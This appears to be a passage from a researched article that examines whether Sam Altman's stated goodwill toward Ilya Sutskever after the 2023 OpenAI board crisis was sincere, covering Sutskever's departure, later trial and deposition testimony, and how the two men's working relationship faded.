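Sutskever was still thinking about who should control AGI in 2025, but he had become less hopeful about the answer. He told Eddy that the person in charge would most likely be someone skilled with power, and that the choice would be "a lot like choosing between different politicians". He thought it would be very hard for a saint to get the job, though worth trying.

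## Whether the goodwill was real and the working relationship survived

In his return memo, Altman wrote that he bore Sutskever no ill will and hoped they would go on working together. Outsiders can check whether that hope came true more easily than whether the goodwill was real, because they can see whether someone still works at a company.

### Sincerity and diplomacy

Journalists who covered the return memo mostly avoided judging whether Altman meant it. Al-Sibai came closest to doubting him, asking whether he was "simply paying lip service" to Sutskever's part in building the company, but called the answer anyone's guess. Axios quoted the passage without commenting on his sincerity. Ten days later, Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk says Ilya Sutskever—the OpenAI chief scientist*, asked how Sutskever's position could not be awkward. Mollman quoted Altman's hope that the two would keep working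 together but left out the clause about unfinished talks, which makes the arrangement look more settled than it was.

There is some reason to think Altman was sincere, since he and Sutskever had got past an earlier quarrel. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that during the 2017 negotiations over OpenAI's structure, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Altman that they did not trust his judgment in the process, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. All three then worked together for six more years. But that message was much milder than Sutskever's later vote to dismiss Altman.

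But Altman also needed to calm his staff and keep Sutskever, so he had good reason to write warmly regardless of how he felt. Competitors wanted Sutskever too, and by 9 December Musk had suggested that he join xAI.

In March 2024, Altman told Fridman that for a month or more after his removal he had been in a "fugue state", drifting through the days and wanting to "crawl into a cave". He wrote the upbeat return memo during that period, which suggests that it didn't fully reflect his mood. He may have been hopeful about the company while miserable himself, and he could have been miserable without resenting Sutskever. Still, he was evidently able to write cheerfully to his staff when he felt terrible, so the warmth of the passage on Sutskever is weak evidence of goodwill by itself.

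### From limbo to departure

According to Mollman, Business Insider reported on 8 December 2023 that Sutskever was in limbo and had become "invisible" at OpenAI. Three months later, when OpenAI published the findings of the WilmerHale review, Fortune noted that he was still with the company. There was little public sign of what he was doing there.

When Fridman asked Altman in March about his relationship with Sutskever, Altman answered, "I love Ilya", and said he hoped they would work together for the rest of his career. But he would not discuss Sutskever's plans, though he had written more than three months earlier that the company was discussing them. He also mentioned a recent dinner party at which Sutskever had played with a puppy. That is better evidence of friendly terms than his saying he loved Sutskever, because other guests could have contradicted it. It doesn't show whether the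 two were working together.

Altman said in the same interview that the removal had made him less trusting by default. He was more critical of his trust in the directors than of his trust in his team, for whom he felt "enormous gratitude and trust and respect". Sutskever had been a director and was still on the team, and Altman did not say which view applied to him.

Sutskever was still chief scientist when he announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving, as Metz (2024) reported in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. In his farewell post, reproduced by Fortune (2024), he said he was confident in OpenAI under Altman, Brockman and Murati. Altman replied publicly that the parting made him very sad and called Sutskever a dear friend and "a guiding light of our field", almost the phrase he had used in the return memo. Altman named Pachocki as the new chief scientist.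 The appointment can look like a reward for loyalty because Pachocki had resigned over Altman's removal, but as director of research he was also an obvious successor.

The working relationship lasted five and a half months after the return memo, at least formally. Altman had only expressed hope that it would continue and mentioned discussions, so he didn't break a commitment when it ended.

### Why Sutskever left

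Under oath in October 2025, Sutskever gave a reason for leaving OpenAI that did not involve Altman. "Ultimately, I had a big new vision," he said, and it seemed to him better suited to a new company. He had announced that company, Safe Superintelligence, in June 2024, and he described its purpose as "a new and different kind of research". CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* linked the new venture to years of tension over Altman's leadership. According to *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever did not make that connection in his answer, and Musk's lawyer did not press him on it.

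Geoffrey Hinton, who had taught Sutskever in Toronto, offered a different explanation. According to Fortune, he told Bloomberg that people like Sutskever wanted to spend significant resources on safety, while people like Altman, who were interested in profits, did not. Hinton did not work at OpenAI, but the company dissolved Sutskever's safety team soon after Sutskever left, which fits Hinton's view. However, Leike, the team's other leader, resigned the same week, and OpenAI might have closed the team because it had lost both leaders. Futurism claimed that Sutskever quit "in a fit of rage", which is hard to believe given his friendly farewell.

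Sutskever also came close to returning, if a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Windows Central is right. Murati and Brockman visited him at home after he quit, bringing letters from his colleagues. Altman visited too and said he was disappointed that OpenAI had not found Sutskever a role in its reorganization. Sutskever seemed increasingly willing to return. Then Brockman called to withdraw the offer because the company was struggling to find Sutskever a suitable position.

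This episode is more revealing than the public tributes. It suggests that Altman wanted Sutskever back enough to ask him in person, and that Sutskever could tolerate the idea of working for him. The obstacle was what Sutskever's job would be, which Altman had left open in the return memo. The episode also makes the "big new vision" look like an incomplete explanation, since someone set on starting a company probably wouldn't consider going back. However, the account is second-hand, and Altman had a business motive for the visit, because executives reportedly feared that OpenAI might collapse without Sutskever.

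### What his change of side meant

Hetzner and Ivanova reported Sutskever's public regret on the morning of Monday, 20 November 2023, when Altman was on his way to Microsoft and no longer Sutskever's boss. Sutskever was therefore not making peace with a chief executive who had already returned. Mollman dated the regret to after Altman's return, which makes it easy to mistake for a reconciliation.

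Sutskever explained at the Musk trial why he had changed his mind about Altman: "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*). Reuters reported that he also testified he had avoided the internet for most of that weekend and at first did not know about Microsoft's plans. That may be why his reversal was so abrupt.

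In his deposition, Sutskever gave a more specific version of the same reason. He recalled that when the executives warned the directors that OpenAI would not survive without Altman, Toner replied that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but at that point "the answer was definitely 'No' for me". He and Toner disagreed about whether removing Altman was worth losing the company, and they could have done so even if they had the same opinion of him.

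He also had money at stake. When asked, he said he had not worried that Saturday about losing his OpenAI shares, and his lawyer told him not to reveal what they were worth. By the time of the trial they were worth about $7 billion. Saving the company protected both his shares and its mission, so we can't tell from his conduct which mattered more to him.

None of this means Sutskever withdrew his criticism of Altman. According to CBS News, he confirmed in the same testimony that he had made the accusations in the board memo. Like Murati, he could distrust Altman and still want him back, so his support for the return is poor evidence that he trusted Altman again.

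Sutskever's farewell post is harder to reconcile with his testimony. In 2024 he vouched for OpenAI under Altman's leadership, but in 2026 he testified that Altman's conduct had not been conducive to creating safe AGI. He may have meant only the conduct that led to Altman's removal and thought that things had since improved. More likely, he was being courteous in 2024. The testimony deserves more weight because he gave it under oath and against his financial interest.

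### Anger and betrayal

The day after Sutskever testified, Altman told the jury that he had been "very angry and hurt and upset" over the removal and that it felt like "an incredible betrayal", as Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. Quartz and Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, also connected the betrayal remark with the removal as a whole. Neither account reports Altman singling out Sutskever. This is a guess, but Altman may have had him particularly in mind, because a betrayal normally involves someone trusted and Sutskever was the only one of the four directors who had founded the company with him.

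Altman spoke warmly of Sutskever elsewhere in his testimony. He said that in the 2017 talks about dividing shares in a for-profit company, he had wanted to "stand up for Greg and Ilya", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The remark also helped his defence, because it made Musk look grasping.

Altman had been much cruder in a January 2025 Bloomberg interview. Futurism quoted him as saying that by the time he returned, the people who "really fucked me and fucked the company were gone". That describes Toner and McCauley well. It less clearly includes Sutskever, who had left the board but still worked at OpenAI.

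Altman's hurt does not contradict "zero ill will", because a person can be hurt by someone without wishing them harm. PC Gamer reported that, on the day of the return memo, Altman told The Verge that his first reaction when the directors approached him about returning had been "I'm hurt and angry". He added that he needed a few minutes to get over it. Altman also went on working with D'Angelo, who had voted to remove him, and told Fridman he was grateful that D'Angelo had stayed.

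A better reason for doubt is that Altman's account of his anger changed. He told Fridman in March 2024 that, apart from one moment on the Sunday night, he would not call his emotions that weekend anger or hate, although he also mentioned a short period of "confusion and rage". In May 2026 he put the anger first. Each account suited him at the time. In 2024 he had just regained his board seat and wanted the affair to seem finished. In 2026 Musk was asking the court to remove Altman from his posts, and a jury that had heard several witnesses call him dishonest might sympathize with someone who had been wronged. Altman was probably angrier than he admitted to Fridman, and "zero" was probably an exaggeration, though a common one among people trying to make up.

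It also matters whether Altman had read Sutskever's 52-page board memo when he wrote the line on 29 November, which none of the testimony or reporting cited here establishes. Sutskever had deliberately kept it from him, and according to Quartz, Altman testified that the directors told him little beyond their charge that he had not been candid. He could have heard about the memo in the twelve days after his firing, since Murati, who had supplied most of the screenshots, was working for him again. If he hadn't heard about it, he was forgiving a vote that Sutskever publicly regretted, which would have been easier than forgiving a memo full of accusations that Sutskever never withdrew.

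By the time of the trial, the two men had apparently fallen out of touch. In his October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that he had last spoken to Altman "maybe ten months ago, a year ago", which would be late 2024, several months after he left OpenAI. He had last spoken to Brockman in mid-2024. The silence between Sutskever and Altman may not reflect hostility, since they ran competing companies and Musk's lawsuit gave both of them a reason to be careful about talking to each other. Still, they stopped speaking within about a year of March 2024, when Altman had hoped to work with Sutskever for the rest of his career.
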